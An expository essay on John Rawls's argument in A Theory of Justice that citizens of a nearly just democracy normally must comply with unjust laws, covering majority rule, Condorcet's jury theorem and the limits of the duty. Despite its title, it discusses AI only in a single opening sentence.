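# Rawls on the duty to obey unjust laws, its limits, and whether they apply to an AI that carries out collective decisions

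## What Rawls was asking and the ideas the question rests on

The problem of political obligation is whether people have a moral duty to obey the law of their country and, if so, where that duty comes from. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave one of the most influential modern answers in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999). Rawls thought that citizens of a reasonably just democracy normally have a duty to comply even with unjust laws, as long as the injustice stays within certain bounds. He did not consider whether the same reasoning holds for an AI system that carries out the decisions of a legislature or an agency, and any answer depends on what his argument about people relies on.

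That argument is in §53 of the book. Rawls sees no difficulty there about complying with just laws under a just constitution. He asks when, and how far, people are "bound to comply with unjust arrangements" (p. 308, revised edition). He first rejects two quick answers. He says it is a mistake to hold that nobody ever has to comply with an unjust law, because a law's injustice is not, in general, a sufficient reason for disobeying it. But he also denies that a law binds us merely because the legislature passed it validly under the existing constitution.

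The first of these denials has serious opponents. In *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, a reply to an earlier essay by Rawls, the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray wrote that the only answer to the question of why he is obliged to obey an unjust law is that he is not. But Murray was strict about what counts as unjust. He thought a minority used the word loosely if it called a tax bill unjust because the bill hurt its income bracket. A statute that imposed euthanasia on people whom the state judged useless would be unjust in the proper sense. Rawls agrees with him on that example, because he does not ask anyone to acquiesce in the denial of basic liberties, which include freedom of the person. They disagree over the cases in between. A tax code that short-changes the poorest citizens year after year is unjust by Rawls's standard, and he thinks people may still have to pay. It is unclear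 whether such a code would be unjust in Murray's strict sense.

Rawls follows the British philosopher W. D. Ross in separating a duty "other things equal" from a duty "all things considered". A duty other things equal is a genuine moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. Someone can therefore have a duty of this kind to comply with a law and still be right, all things considered, to break it.

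### Justice, and what to do without it

To call a law unjust one needs a standard. Rawls's standard consists of two principles, which apply in the first place to the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, economic and social institutions taken together. The first principle gives every person the same basic liberties, such as voting, speech, conscience and freedom of the person. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, sets out the order of priority: liberty comes before the whole of the second principle, and within the second principle opportunity comes before the difference principle. A society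 may not trade away some people's freedom of speech for faster growth. (Walton quotes a later wording in which Rawls promises a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties, where the 1999 edition speaks of the greatest equal liberty. Little in the argument about unjust laws turns on this.)

Rawls argues that people would agree to the two principles in a thought experiment he calls the original position. In it, a group must settle the basic terms of their society. Each member wants to do well for themselves, but a "veil of ignorance" keeps them from knowing their own class, talents or beliefs, so they cannot rig the terms in their own favour. The agreement is hypothetical, and Rawls does not claim that it binds anyone as a signed contract would. The parties choose principles for institutions first and principles for individuals afterwards.

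The parties also assume that everyone will comply strictly with whatever they choose. Rawls calls this part of his work ideal theory. It describes a perfectly just society under favourable conditions, where the question of obeying unjust laws would never come up. One part of nonideal theory deals with natural limitations and historical bad luck. Another deals with what to do when people or institutions fall short of justice, and it covers punishment, just war, militant resistance and civil disobedience. Rawls concedes on page 309 that his theory does not yet apply directly to these problems, and he takes up "but one fragment" of them. He asks only about a nearly just society. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a reprint of his §55, describes such a society as well-ordered for the most part, but with some serious violations of justice. Rawls assumes that it has to be a democracy, so his argument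 does not cover whether the subjects of a dictatorship should obey.

### Natural duty and obligation

Rawls distinguishes duties from obligations, though ordinary English treats them as more or less the same thing. An obligation arises from something a person has voluntarily done, such as making a promise, joining a game or running for office. The rules of an institution or practice determine what the obligation requires, and the person owes it to particular people, those who cooperate in the arrangement. Rawls traces all obligations to the principle of fairness, under which those who accept the benefits of a just scheme, or use its opportunities to advance their own interests, must do their part in it.

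People owe natural duties to persons generally, whatever they have agreed to or done. Rawls's examples include the duty not to be cruel and the duty to help someone in danger when the risk to oneself is not excessive. A cruel person cannot defend their cruelty by saying they never promised to be kind. *Natural duty of justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) contrasts natural duties with the duties that come with an office or a social position, which need not have moral force because the institution behind the office may be morally indefensible. A tax inspector, for example, has a moral reason to do what her job description requires only if a moral principle supports doing it.

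The natural duty that matters most for obedience to law is the duty of justice, which Rawls divides into two parts in §19 (p. 99). The first is to support and obey just institutions that "exist and apply to us". The second is "to further just arrangements not yet established", and applies "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves". In §51 he restates both parts in nearly the same terms, but adds that we are to do our share in just institutions and lowers the limit from "too much cost" to "little cost". In both sections he concludes that everyone has a natural duty to do what the institutions require of him, provided that the basic structure is "just, or as just as it is reasonable to expect".

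That last phrase means the duty can apply to real countries, which have faults. Without it, a duty to support just institutions, read strictly, would apply to no society that has ever existed. But the phrase leaves it somewhat vague how much injustice it is reasonable to expect.

On page 98 Rawls says that for ordinary citizens there is "no political obligation, strictly speaking", because it is unclear what the binding act would be or who has performed it. They have only the natural duty. Officeholders, and people who have done well out of the system, have both the natural duty and an obligation. Rawls calls this another sense of *noblesse oblige*.

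### Why choose this duty?

Rawls still has to show that the parties in the original position would choose the duty of justice over the alternatives. He does this in §51, where he considers two of them and admits that his argument is abbreviated.

One principle the parties could adopt for individuals is utility, which requires each person to do whatever produces the most satisfaction overall. Rawls objects that this does not fit what they have already chosen. The parties have adopted the two principles of justice for institutions, so a legislator should back the bill that best satisfies those principles. If they also adopt utility for individuals, she should back the bill that maximises satisfaction. These can be different bills, in which case she cannot follow both instructions. A duty to support institutions that satisfy the two principles cannot produce this conflict, because the parties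 base it on those same principles. The argument is a good one, but it should persuade only people who accept the two principles. A utilitarian who rejected them at the earlier stage can adopt utility for individuals without inconsistency.

The alternative that looks more natural in a contract theory is to make the tie voluntary, so that just institutions bind only those who have promised to comply or have accepted the benefits. Rawls grants that this seems closer to the spirit of free consent, but replies that the parties would gain nothing by it. The point of insisting on consent is to protect liberty, and the first principle, which has priority over everything else, already guarantees the full set of equal liberties.

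His further and more important reply is about stability. Just institutions supply public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute. Everyone therefore has some temptation to shirk, since each person gets back only a small fraction of the value of the taxes they pay. Even people with no wish to shirk may stop contributing if they suspect that others have stopped. Rawls mentions disarmament agreements, where mutual fear can condemn even just men to permanent hostility. Suppose the law bound only those who had voluntarily accepted the benefits of the political system. People are born into that system, so it is hard to say when they accepted it. Even if philosophers could say, citizens might still wonder whether their neighbours were bound, or thought they were. Trust would weaken, and the state might have to rely more on force. A duty that binds everyone regardless of what they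 have done avoids these problems, and Rawls calls it "the easiest and most direct way" to secure just institutions.

Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds these arguments sketchy. Rawls limits the sacrifice required only in the second half of the duty, which is to help set up new institutions, and Klosko asks whether the limit covers the first half as well. If it does, the duty is too weak, because paying taxes and serving in the army can require great sacrifices, including people's lives. If it does not, the duty of justice is far more demanding than the duty to help a stranger, and Rawls needs to explain why self-interested parties would agree to it. The stability argument partly answers this, since parties who need public order have reason to want a duty that still binds when compliance becomes burdensome, but Rawls does not spell this out. Klosko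 proposes that the parties would choose a version of the principle of fairness that binds everyone who receives the state's essential benefits, whether or not they have "accepted" them.

### From fair play to natural duty

This would take Rawls part of the way back to a view he once held. In 1964 he published "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play", which *Political obligation* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) describes as his first sustained discussion of the subject. He assumed there that people in acceptably just societies have a moral obligation to obey the law, and looked for the general principle behind it. He started from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1955 argument that people who restrict their liberty for a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit.

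Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes Rawls's more exact version. It concerns a just scheme of cooperation that benefits everyone involved, but only if all or nearly all of them cooperate. Cooperating requires some sacrifice or some loss of liberty, and a person could skip his share and still enjoy the benefits as long as the others carried on. Under these conditions, anyone who has accepted the benefits has a duty of fair play to do his part.

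Rawls treated the law as a scheme of this kind. *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation* (2011), a blog commentary on the essay, explains that on this view citizens owe obedience to one another and not to the legislators. Voting decides which policy takes effect but does not ensure that the policy is good. If the constitution is just, citizens who comply with the result have grounds for indignation against those who do not.

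Murray doubted that this creates a real obligation. He pointed out that society can keep going even if some people do not play fair, and asked why any particular person should have to. Simmons gives what looks like a sound reply, though he was answering a different critic. Suppose a town bans evening lawn-watering to protect its water pressure, even though half of the residents could water their lawns without lowering it. A resident who waters his lawn anyway does no damage, but he still treats his neighbours unfairly because he takes advantage of their restraint without showing any himself.

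The more troublesome part of the 1964 view is its requirement that people have "accepted" the benefits. (*Natural duty of justice* describes the early view as resting on the "mere receipt" of benefits. This seems to be a slip, since Rawls requires acceptance both in the passages Simmons quotes and in Murray's summary at the time.) Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that increases his strength and intelligence. He has benefited, but nobody would say that he accepted the benefit. Most citizens receive public order and national defence in much the same way, whether they want them or not. If obligation requires acceptance, then fair play will not bind the population at large, and Rawls came to agree.

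He seems to have changed his mind in stages. According to *Rawls and the Justification of Civil Disobedience* (2011), a later post on the same blog, by 1969 he was already writing of a duty to support just and efficient institutions, in a paper on civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice*, the natural duty of justice is the main ground of the duty to obey for citizens generally, and fairness is secondary.

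Rawls makes a second, more awkward correction in note 13 to §53 (p. 310). The 1964 essay had claimed that unjust laws can bind, and he admits in the note that he had not seen the need for a further explanation. Replacing fair play with the natural duty of justice does not supply one, because both principles, as they stand, presuppose that institutions are just. To explain why an unjust law should bind anyone, he turns to the constitution and to what people accept when they agree to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

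## Why Rawls thinks unjust laws can bind

Rawls assumes that people can have a duty to obey an unjust law, and he aims to explain that duty rather than persuade someone who doubts it. On page 310 he says that most writers would accept that an unjust law can bind, at least in a nearly just society, and he asks how to account for "this fact". A doubter who accepted his premises would still have to accept the duty.

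He also changes the order of his argument. Murray had complained that the 1964 essay started from the hard case, the unjust law, when the prior question was why anyone is obliged to obey the law at all. In §53 Rawls takes the easy case of just laws first and then looks for what he must add to reach the unjust ones. He does not number his steps, but they come to roughly this (pp. 310–312):

1. Everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions, but this does not by itself cover unjust laws.
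2. A nearly just society has a just constitution, so its citizens have a duty to support that constitution.
3. A just constitution is an imperfect procedure. No feasible political process guarantees just laws.
4. The process has to rely largely on voting, and some suitably restricted form of majority rule is a practical necessity.
5. Majorities are bound to make mistakes, sometimes because they lack knowledge or judgment and sometimes because they are partial and self-interested. Majority rule will therefore produce some unjust laws.
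6. To support a just constitution is to go along with its essential principles, and majority rule is one of them.
7. To go along with majority rule is to comply with the laws it produces, including unjust ones, as long as the injustice stays within certain limits.
8. So citizens of a nearly just society normally have a duty to comply with unjust laws that stay within those limits.

Rawls states every step except the seventh, which he seems to take for granted. Critics have attacked the move from supporting a constitution to obeying each law made under it. In the second step, Rawls also postulates a constitution that "more or less" satisfies the principles of justice and then speaks of it as just. This small shift probably doesn't weaken his argument, because his duty of justice already extends to institutions that are as just as it is reasonable to expect.

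Rawls describes the conclusion as "not much stronger" than the duty to comply with just laws (p. 312), which seems to understate it. A just law against assault requires only what people should do anyway. An unjust law usually lacks that independent support, so the whole reason for complying has to come from the constitution.

Walton has a shorter argument for extending the duty to obey from just laws to unjust ones, based on the meaning of obedience. Someone who returns a dropped wallet because he thinks it wrong to take other people's property does what the law requires, but on Walton's account he is not obeying it. To obey is to do what a law requires because the law requires it, which philosophers call acting for a content-independent reason. A person who complies only with laws he judges just is acting on his own judgment, so a duty that covered only just laws would not be a duty to obey.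 The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz, whom Walton is answering, thinks obedience is simply doing what the law requires, for whatever reason. If he is right, Walton's argument fails. Even if Walton is right about the word, he has shown only that a duty to obey, if there is one, extends to unjust laws. Rawls still needs to appeal to the constitution to show that there is such a duty.

### Procedures that can go wrong

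The third step relies on §14, where Rawls classifies procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right result and whether the procedure is sure to reach it.

Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with the division of a cake. Assume that equal slices are fair. If the person who cuts the cake has to take the last slice, he will cut equally, since that gets him the largest share he can hope for. The standard of fairness exists before the cake is cut, and the procedure always meets it. Rawls thinks perfect procedural justice is rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake.

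A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is that the court convicts the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But nobody can design rules of evidence that always produce this result, so a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent man.

In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a fair outcome independent of the procedure. If people make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. But the bets must actually take place, so a thief has no fair claim to stolen money just because he could have won the same amount by betting.

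Rawls puts constitutions in the same class as trials. In §31 he imagines people choosing and applying the principles of justice in four stages: the original position, a constitutional convention, a legislature, and a last stage at which judges and administrators apply the rules and citizens follow them. The veil of ignorance lifts by degrees, so delegates to the convention know their society's resources, level of economic development and political culture, but not their own place in it. Having already agreed on the principles of justice, they choose, from the constitutions that protect the equal liberties, the one most likely to lead to just and effective laws. None of these constitutions guarantees just laws, so the delegates accept that the one they choose will sometimes fail.

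The comparison with a trial is not exact. When a fair trial convicts an innocent man, Rawls says, the injustice "springs from no human fault" (p. 75). Some unjust laws come about that way, because legislators misjudge a policy's effects, but others pass because a majority put its own interests first. Rawls's fifth step covers both, although people have more to complain of when they lose out to greed than to an honest mistake. He can allow for some selfishness, but not for a legislature in which everyone always voted for their own interest, because it would not be aiming at justice, whereas a trial aims at the truth. He more or less concedes this in §54, where he says there seems to be no way to design a process that produces just laws if citizens and legislators take a narrow view (p. 317).

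### Laws that a vote can settle

Some laws that people call unjust do not test Rawls's argument, because the principles of justice often leave a range of acceptable options. Rawls's example is the rate of savings, or how much each generation should put aside for later ones. His principle of just savings excludes certain extremes but does not specify a rate between them. In a democracy, the legislature chooses one. Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. There is an independent standard, as in a trial, but it fixes only the outer limits. Within those limits, whatever rate the vote selects is just, as any outcome of fair bets is fair.

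A law lies in the range if rational legislators, conscientiously trying to follow the principles of justice, could reasonably favour it. The majority's decision is then "practically authoritative, though not definitive" (p. 318), and those who disagree cannot convincingly show from the public conception of justice that it is wrong. In §31 Rawls makes the stronger claim that laws in the allowed range are just once the legislature has enacted them under a just constitution (p. 176). This does not quite match the statement on p. 318, which implies only that such laws are hard to prove unjust. The difference does not affect compliance, because on either account a citizen who wanted a higher savings rate and lost the vote cannot show that the result is unjust.

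A lot of economic legislation falls in this range, or close enough that nobody can be sure whether it does. Rawls thinks violations of the equal liberties are often obvious, whereas applying the difference principle precisely takes more information than anyone is likely to have. Often the most one can say of an economic policy is that it is "at least not clearly unjust" (p. 174). Suppose a legislature raises the sales tax to pay for schools. The tax falls hardest on the poor, but the schools may help them most, so conscientious people could vote either way.

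Suppose a legislature exempts large estates from the land tax and makes up the revenue with a tax on food, and nobody can give a credible reason why this helps the poorest in the long run. The law is outside the range of those a conscientious legislator could favour, and the majority's vote does not make it just. But on Rawls's argument people still have to pay the food tax, as long as the burden on them stays within his limits. He needs the argument for laws of this sort. There may be fewer of them than §53 suggests at first, because the plainest injustices are denials of basic liberties, which the duty does not cover.

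Rawls does not carefully distinguish unjust laws from laws that people merely think unjust. On page 308 he asks about "unjust arrangements", and on page 311 about laws "that we think are unjust". Someone who objects to the sales tax has reason to doubt his own judgment, since other sensible people disagree with him. The food tax gives people no such reason for doubt, so if they have to pay it, that can only be because it came out of a procedure they ought to support.

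### What delegates would accept

A contract theorist has to explain how anyone could agree to such a procedure. Rawls borrows a phrase from the economist I. M. D. Little and asks how people who are "free and still without chains" could rationally accept a rule that may put other people's opinions into effect instead of their own.

Rawls answers from the standpoint of the constitutional convention. Only a few procedures have any chance of acceptance, and none would always decide in a given delegate's favour, but agreeing to one is clearly better than having no agreement. Each delegate might prefer a constitution under which his own view always prevailed, but the others would never accept it, just as nobody in the original position would agree to let one person ride free on everyone else's cooperation. Even well-meaning delegates will disagree about what justice requires, so they accept the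 risk of suffering from the defects in "one another's knowledge and sense of justice" (p. 312) in return for a procedure that can make laws. They set conditions on how heavy the burdens may be and how they fall on different groups.

Rawls mostly assumes majority rule "for simplicity", but in §54 he adds that it is compatible with equal liberty and has a certain naturalness. If a minority could decide, there would be no obvious way to choose which minority, and people would no longer count equally. He thinks majority rule must be accompanied by free speech, free assembly and a fair chance to influence legislation. Constitutions may also restrict what majorities can do, though he warns that entrenched minorities often use such restrictions to keep advantages they should not have.

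The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but Rawls compares majority rule only with having no agreement at all. Delegates might instead consider majority rule with an understanding that citizens may ignore any law they sincerely believe to be unjust. Rawls can reasonably reply that, because opinions of justice clash so often, people on the losing side would treat many contested laws as optional and the procedure would no longer be effective. It is less clear that he can rule out a narrower exception for laws as plainly unjust as the food tax. He could rightly object that people would disagree about which laws were plain enough, but he relies on a similar judgment himself when he asks citizens to recognise which laws exceed the limits of injustice.

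The imagined agreement at the convention helps to show that majority rule is reasonable even for people who will sometimes lose, which supports the fourth and sixth steps. None of the eight steps mentions an agreement, and the convention gives citizens no new ground of duty beyond the duty of justice. In this respect it is like the original position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a hypothetical perspective for moral reasoning.

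It also helps to set the duty's limits. Some of these limits would hold without it, because a constitution that failed to protect basic liberties would not be just, and the duty to support just institutions would not apply. The requirement that the burdens of injustice be spread fairly over time is harder to derive from the duty of justice alone. It makes more sense as a condition people would insist on before accepting the risk of losing. Klosko similarly argues that the parties in the original position will adopt a duty of this kind only if its benefits outweigh its burdens, which he calls the "benefit condition". An unjust law adds to the burdens, so parties who reason this way would want to know how heavy those burdens could become.

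### Complying, not opposing, and carrying out

The resulting duty is weaker than it may sound. On page 311 Rawls says that people must obey unjust laws and policies, or at any rate must not "oppose them by illegal means". He does not explain this qualification, but he may have added it because of the word "policies". An unjust foreign policy does not order most citizens to do anything, so they can hardly comply with it, but they can refrain from blockading the ministry. If the qualification also applies to laws, someone who quietly failed to do what an unjust law required, with no wish to obstruct it, might not count as opposing it. The narrower reading, which applies the qualification only to policies, fits the text better, since Rawls concludes on the next page that there is normally a duty to comply with unjust laws, without repeating the qualification.

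Either way, citizens can still speak against the law, challenge it in court and try to vote out the people who passed it. Rawls doesn't say in §53 that they must help it succeed.

Carrying out an unjust law is different from putting up with one. The shopper who pays the food tax bears an injustice herself, while the official who seizes the goods of people who cannot pay imposes it on others. Rawls writes almost entirely about people in the shopper's position, who "put up with" unjust laws, accept hardships and share in the imperfections of the system. His delegates accept the risk of suffering from each other's mistakes, but we would need a further argument to show that they would also accept a duty to inflict those mistakes on others.

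One could try to argue that officials have a duty to administer unjust laws. The delegates want effective legislation, and laws have no effect unless somebody administers them, so the delegates have reason to want officials who will carry out even mistaken laws. Officials also have an obligation of fairness in addition to the natural duty, but Rawls does not say in §53 how far that obligation extends to administering injustice. The line between suffering injustice and inflicting it is also not perfectly sharp, since ordinary taxpayers help to fund unjust policies that harm other people.

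### Why losing a vote does not make someone wrong

Rawls says in §54 that citizens normally submit their conduct, but not their judgment, to democratic authority (pp. 313–314). They accept that a vote establishes a binding rule, other things equal, but need not agree that the rule is just. He thinks it would be a mistake to let the vote decide that question.

He explains this by contrasting legislatures with markets. Under the textbook assumptions, an ideal market always reaches an efficient outcome, even though buyers and sellers pursue their own advantage and may have no idea what an efficient outcome is. Anyone who understands the theory has to agree that the result is efficient. Members of an ideal legislature, by contrast, vote on what justice requires, and they can get it wrong even if they are all rational and impartial. An outvoted citizen can therefore obey the new law and still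 say that it is unjust. Such dissent is also useful, because a just constitution relies partly on the good judgment of citizens and legislators, and citizens who adopted the majority's view after every vote would be slow to notice their country's mistakes.

There is a mathematical result that might seem to undermine this. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet argued that majorities can be far more reliable than the individuals who compose them. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of *n* voters (an odd number) independently has the same chance *p* of choosing it. The chance that the majority is correct is then

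$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and among 101 voters about 98 per cent. The chance approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, call such results the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend voting as a way of finding right answers. If these results held for real legislatures, a citizen on the losing side of a large vote would have strong evidence that he was mistaken.

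Rawls grants that his ideal legislature resembles a panel of experts who pool their opinions, but he thinks it would be wrong to conclude that a large majority is almost certainly right (p. 315). One of his reasons is that this conclusion holds only if the typical legislator is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 legislators has a 40 per cent chance of being right instead of 60, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. His other reason is that legislators talk to each other, so their votes are not independent and "the simpler sorts of probabilistic reasoning do not apply".

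The second doubt has held up well. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) treats independence among voters as quite unrealistic, and confirms that the theorem as stated is false without it. Suppose all 101 legislators rely on the same economic forecast, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and vote as it indicates. The majority is then also right 60 per cent of the time, and adding members makes no difference. This can happen even if the legislators never talk to each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a courtroom, and the members of many expert panels, are not independent in the way that Condorcet's model requires. Discussion adds mutual influence, and some models also include an opinion leader who sways many votes at once, an approach that *Bridging Dependence* (2026)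 describes as standard.

But dependence does not always make majorities unreliable. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have found settings in which collective accuracy stays high and others in which it fails. Rawls thinks that discussion usually helps, because no legislator knows everything the others know or can make all the inferences they can make together. In an earlier paper, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) find a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Debate could produce such a tension, because when legislators share what they know, each of them may judge better, but their votes also become more alike. So Rawls can reasonably say that the theorem does not prove majorities right, and he does not claim that they are usually wrong.

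He also refuses to give extra weight to legislators who feel strongly or are very sure of themselves (p. 317). He doubts that confident people are more often right, and suggests that some of the less confident may be more aware of the complexities of the case. This is an objection to weighting votes by confidence, so it does not conflict with the mathematical case for weighting them by competence. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that when voters' competences are known and their information is independent, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Under that rule, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would get more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time.

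### The duty of civility

Since any workable constitution will have defects, Rawls thinks people owe each other some restraint in how they respond to those defects. He calls this the duty of civility (p. 312). It forbids people to use the faults of their institutions as a "too ready excuse" for not complying, or to exploit inevitable loopholes in the rules for their own advantage. Someone who stops paying income tax because the pension law is badly drafted breaches this duty, and so does a firm that shifts its profits through a gap in the tax code, even if it has broken no law.

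Rawls argues that without this duty, mutual trust is liable to break down. If people see their neighbours treat every flaw in the system as a personal exemption, they will be less willing to carry their own share of its burdens. The duty still allows people to cite an injustice as a reason for disobedience, provided they are not "too ready" to do so, but Rawls does not say how serious the injustice must be to meet that condition.

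In his later work Rawls used "duty of civility" for something else. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Duty of civility*, describe a set of requirements tied to public reason, the kind of reasoning that citizens and officials owe each other when they settle constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* Rawls says that officials fulfil the duty when they explain their fundamental political positions in terms of the political conception of justice they regard as most reasonable. *Political Liberalism, Natural Duty of Justice and Moral Duty of Civility* argues that people who disagree deeply but reasonably fulfil their natural duty of justice by respecting the boundaries of public reason. That may be right, but the duty of civility in §53 concerns how to live with bad laws, not how to argue for better ones.

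## The limits Rawls sets on the duty

The delegates at Rawls's constitutional convention agree to put up with unjust laws only on certain conditions, which he sets out on page 312. In the long run, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups. The hardship of unjust policies should not weigh too heavily in any particular case. Nobody has to acquiesce in the denial of basic liberties. Rawls also assumes throughout that the society is nearly just, which is a fourth condition.

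Rawls limits the duty to comply with unjust laws to nearly just societies because it depends on the duty to support a just constitution. Under a tyrant there is no such constitution, so Rawls's argument gives the tyrant's subjects no reason to comply with an unjust law just because it is the law. They still have natural duties, such as the duty not to injure others, which hold under any regime and cover much of what a criminal code forbids.

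The requirement that injustice be spread evenly comes from the delegates' agreement at the convention. Each delegate accepts the risk of suffering from other people's mistakes because the others accept it too. Rawls says that we submit to democratic authority only as far as we must to "share equitably" in the system's inevitable imperfections, and the sharing is not equitable when one group bears nearly all of the injustice. He gives no separate reason for the limit on hardship in particular cases, but it probably rests on the same agreement. Delegates who do not know their own place in society have to consider that a law may ruin them, and they would take little comfort in knowing that the next law will ruin someone else.

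Rawls gives two reasons why the duty does not require citizens to accept the denial of basic liberties. The parties in the original position could not have meant the duty of justice to include acquiescing in that loss, and such a requirement would not fit the delegates' understanding of what majorities have a right to do. Both reasons seem sound on his premises, since the parties and the delegates put equal liberty first. Rawls writes of "our own and others'" basic liberties, so a citizen who keeps her vote need not go along with a law that takes away her neighbour's.

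Rawls is firmer about basic liberties than about group burdens. He says we are "certainly" not required to acquiesce in the loss of basic liberties, but calls the duty to comply only "problematic" for permanent minorities that have suffered injustice for many years. He does not call their duty void, though he does say on page 332 that agreements to cooperate in an unjustified attack are "void ab initio", or void from the start. "Problematic" could mean that it is unclear whether these minorities still have the duty, or that they have it but other reasons will often outweigh it. In §57 Rawls expects long-suffering minorities to hold back from protest in some circumstances, and he derives this restraint from the natural duty of justice, which suggests that their duty to comply has not lapsed altogether. But they might owe the constitution this restraint without owing compliance with the laws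 that hurt them.

According to Walton, Rawls says that the duty of justice cannot support an obligation to obey if a minority is permanently deprived of basic liberties. Walton cites the philosopher David Lyons, who thinks Rawls was alluding to Jim Crow. Walton's summary seems to combine two separate sentences from Rawls. Rawls's doubt about permanent minorities also covers a minority that keeps every basic liberty but loses out for decades over taxes, roads and schools.

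### Three groups and 120 units

To separate the conditions, suppose that a nearly just society contains three groups of equal size (farmers, miners and clerks). Over twenty years, its legislature passes unjust laws that cause these groups to lose a total of 120 units, measured in money or its equivalent.

| Case | Farmers | Miners | Clerks | Heaviest single law | Condition in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
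| 1. Twelve laws costing 10 each, four on each group | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | None |
| 2. Twelve laws costing 10 each, all on the miners | 0 | 120 | 0 | 10 | Even spread over groups |
| 3. Three laws costing 40 each, one on each group | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Hardship in a particular case |
| 4. As in case 1, but the clerks also lose the vote | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | Basic liberties |

In case 1 everyone has a grievance but normally has to comply. Each group wrongly loses a third of the total, and no law takes more than 10 units, which we can assume is bearable.

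In case 2, no law is worse than the laws in case 1. A miner who looked only at the latest law would find nothing in it that releases him from the duty to comply. He would have to look at the whole record to see that his group has borne three times its even share while the farmers and clerks have borne nothing. If this goes on long enough, the miners become a permanent minority and their duty to comply becomes problematic.

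Each group's total loss is the same in case 3 as in case 1, but it comes all at once. A household may get through four losses of 10 over twenty years and be ruined by one loss of 40. A loss of 40 may also be bearable, in which case people would still have to comply. Rawls does not say how to tell whether a loss is bearable.

Case 4 adds no economic cost, but neither the clerks nor the farmers and miners have to acquiesce in the clerks' loss of the vote. The legislature could not make up for that loss by repealing the four laws that burden the clerks, because Rawls does not let a society trade basic liberties for economic gains. It is less clear whether the clerks must still comply with those four laws. If they could vote when the legislature passed the laws, they seem to be in the same position as everyone else. Their duty to comply with laws passed after they lost the vote is more doubtful,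 since Rawls says that majority rule must operate against a background of equal political liberty (p. 313), which the clerks no longer have.

The example assumes that the country is nearly just, so none of the cases tests that condition. One could test it by keeping the laws of case 1 but putting the country under the rule of a single family. The burdens would be the same, but Rawls's argument would no longer give anyone a duty to bear them.

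Rawls gives no units or thresholds for judging whether a split is even enough. A split of 45, 40 and 35 presumably is, and a split of 0, 120 and 0 is not, but §53 does not settle whether people would have to put up with 60, 40 and 20. He probably would not have seen this as a failing, since he warns in §55, on civil disobedience, that precise principles for deciding actual cases are "clearly out of the question".

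Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose that in case 1 the four laws that burden the miners come first. When the fourth arrives, the miners have already lost 30 units and nobody else has lost anything, which is how case 2 begins. They have to decide whether to comply without knowing which case they are in. A long-run test can identify a bad pattern only after people have lived under it for a long time.

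The result also depends on how one divides people into groups. The burden in case 1 is even across occupations, but if everyone who loses is a tenant, tenants bear all 120 units and homeowners bear none. Rawls refers only to "different groups in society". His concern with permanent minorities suggests that the divisions that matter are those in which the same group keeps losing votes, but he does not say so explicitly.

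### Where the injustice comes from

Rawls thinks people's response to an injustice should depend partly on its source, and he distinguishes two sources (p. 309). Laws and institutions may depart from publicly accepted standards that are more or less just. Or they may conform to a conception of justice, held by the society or its dominant class, that is unreasonable and perhaps clearly unjust.

Rawls says that civil disobedience presupposes that protesters can appeal to the majority's own principles. Two countries might both spend almost nothing on schools for miners' children and teach them equally badly. If nearly everyone in the first country professes to believe that all children should have an equal start in life, the miners there can make such an appeal. If the accepted view in the second is that miners' children belong in the mines, the miners there have much less to appeal to.

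In §59 Rawls says the majority and the miners can hold different theories of justice, as long as those theories support the same judgment in the case at hand and would still do so if the two sides changed places. He calls this an overlapping consensus. The second condition excludes people who demand toleration from the majority but would deny it to others if they had the power.

Rawls does not think that every mistaken public standard justifies resistance. Roughly, he judges how reasonable a conception of justice is by the strength of the parties' case for choosing it in the original position. By this test, many conceptions other than his own are good enough to live with, including utilitarian ones "when they are not too rigorously interpreted" (p. 310). What people should do depends on how reasonable the accepted doctrine is and what means they have of changing it. If the governing principles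 serve narrow class interests, people may have no choice but to oppose both the principles and the institutions based on them, in whatever ways promise some success.

Walton infers that people in a society of this last kind have no duty to comply. This seems right, because the duty depends on the society being nearly just, and a society governed by class interest is not. Where the majority has failed to live up to a more or less just standard, people normally do have the duty, and the question is whether something else outweighs it. Rawls admits that he has no workable theory of how the two sources of injustice affect political duty, and most real societies presumably contain some of each.

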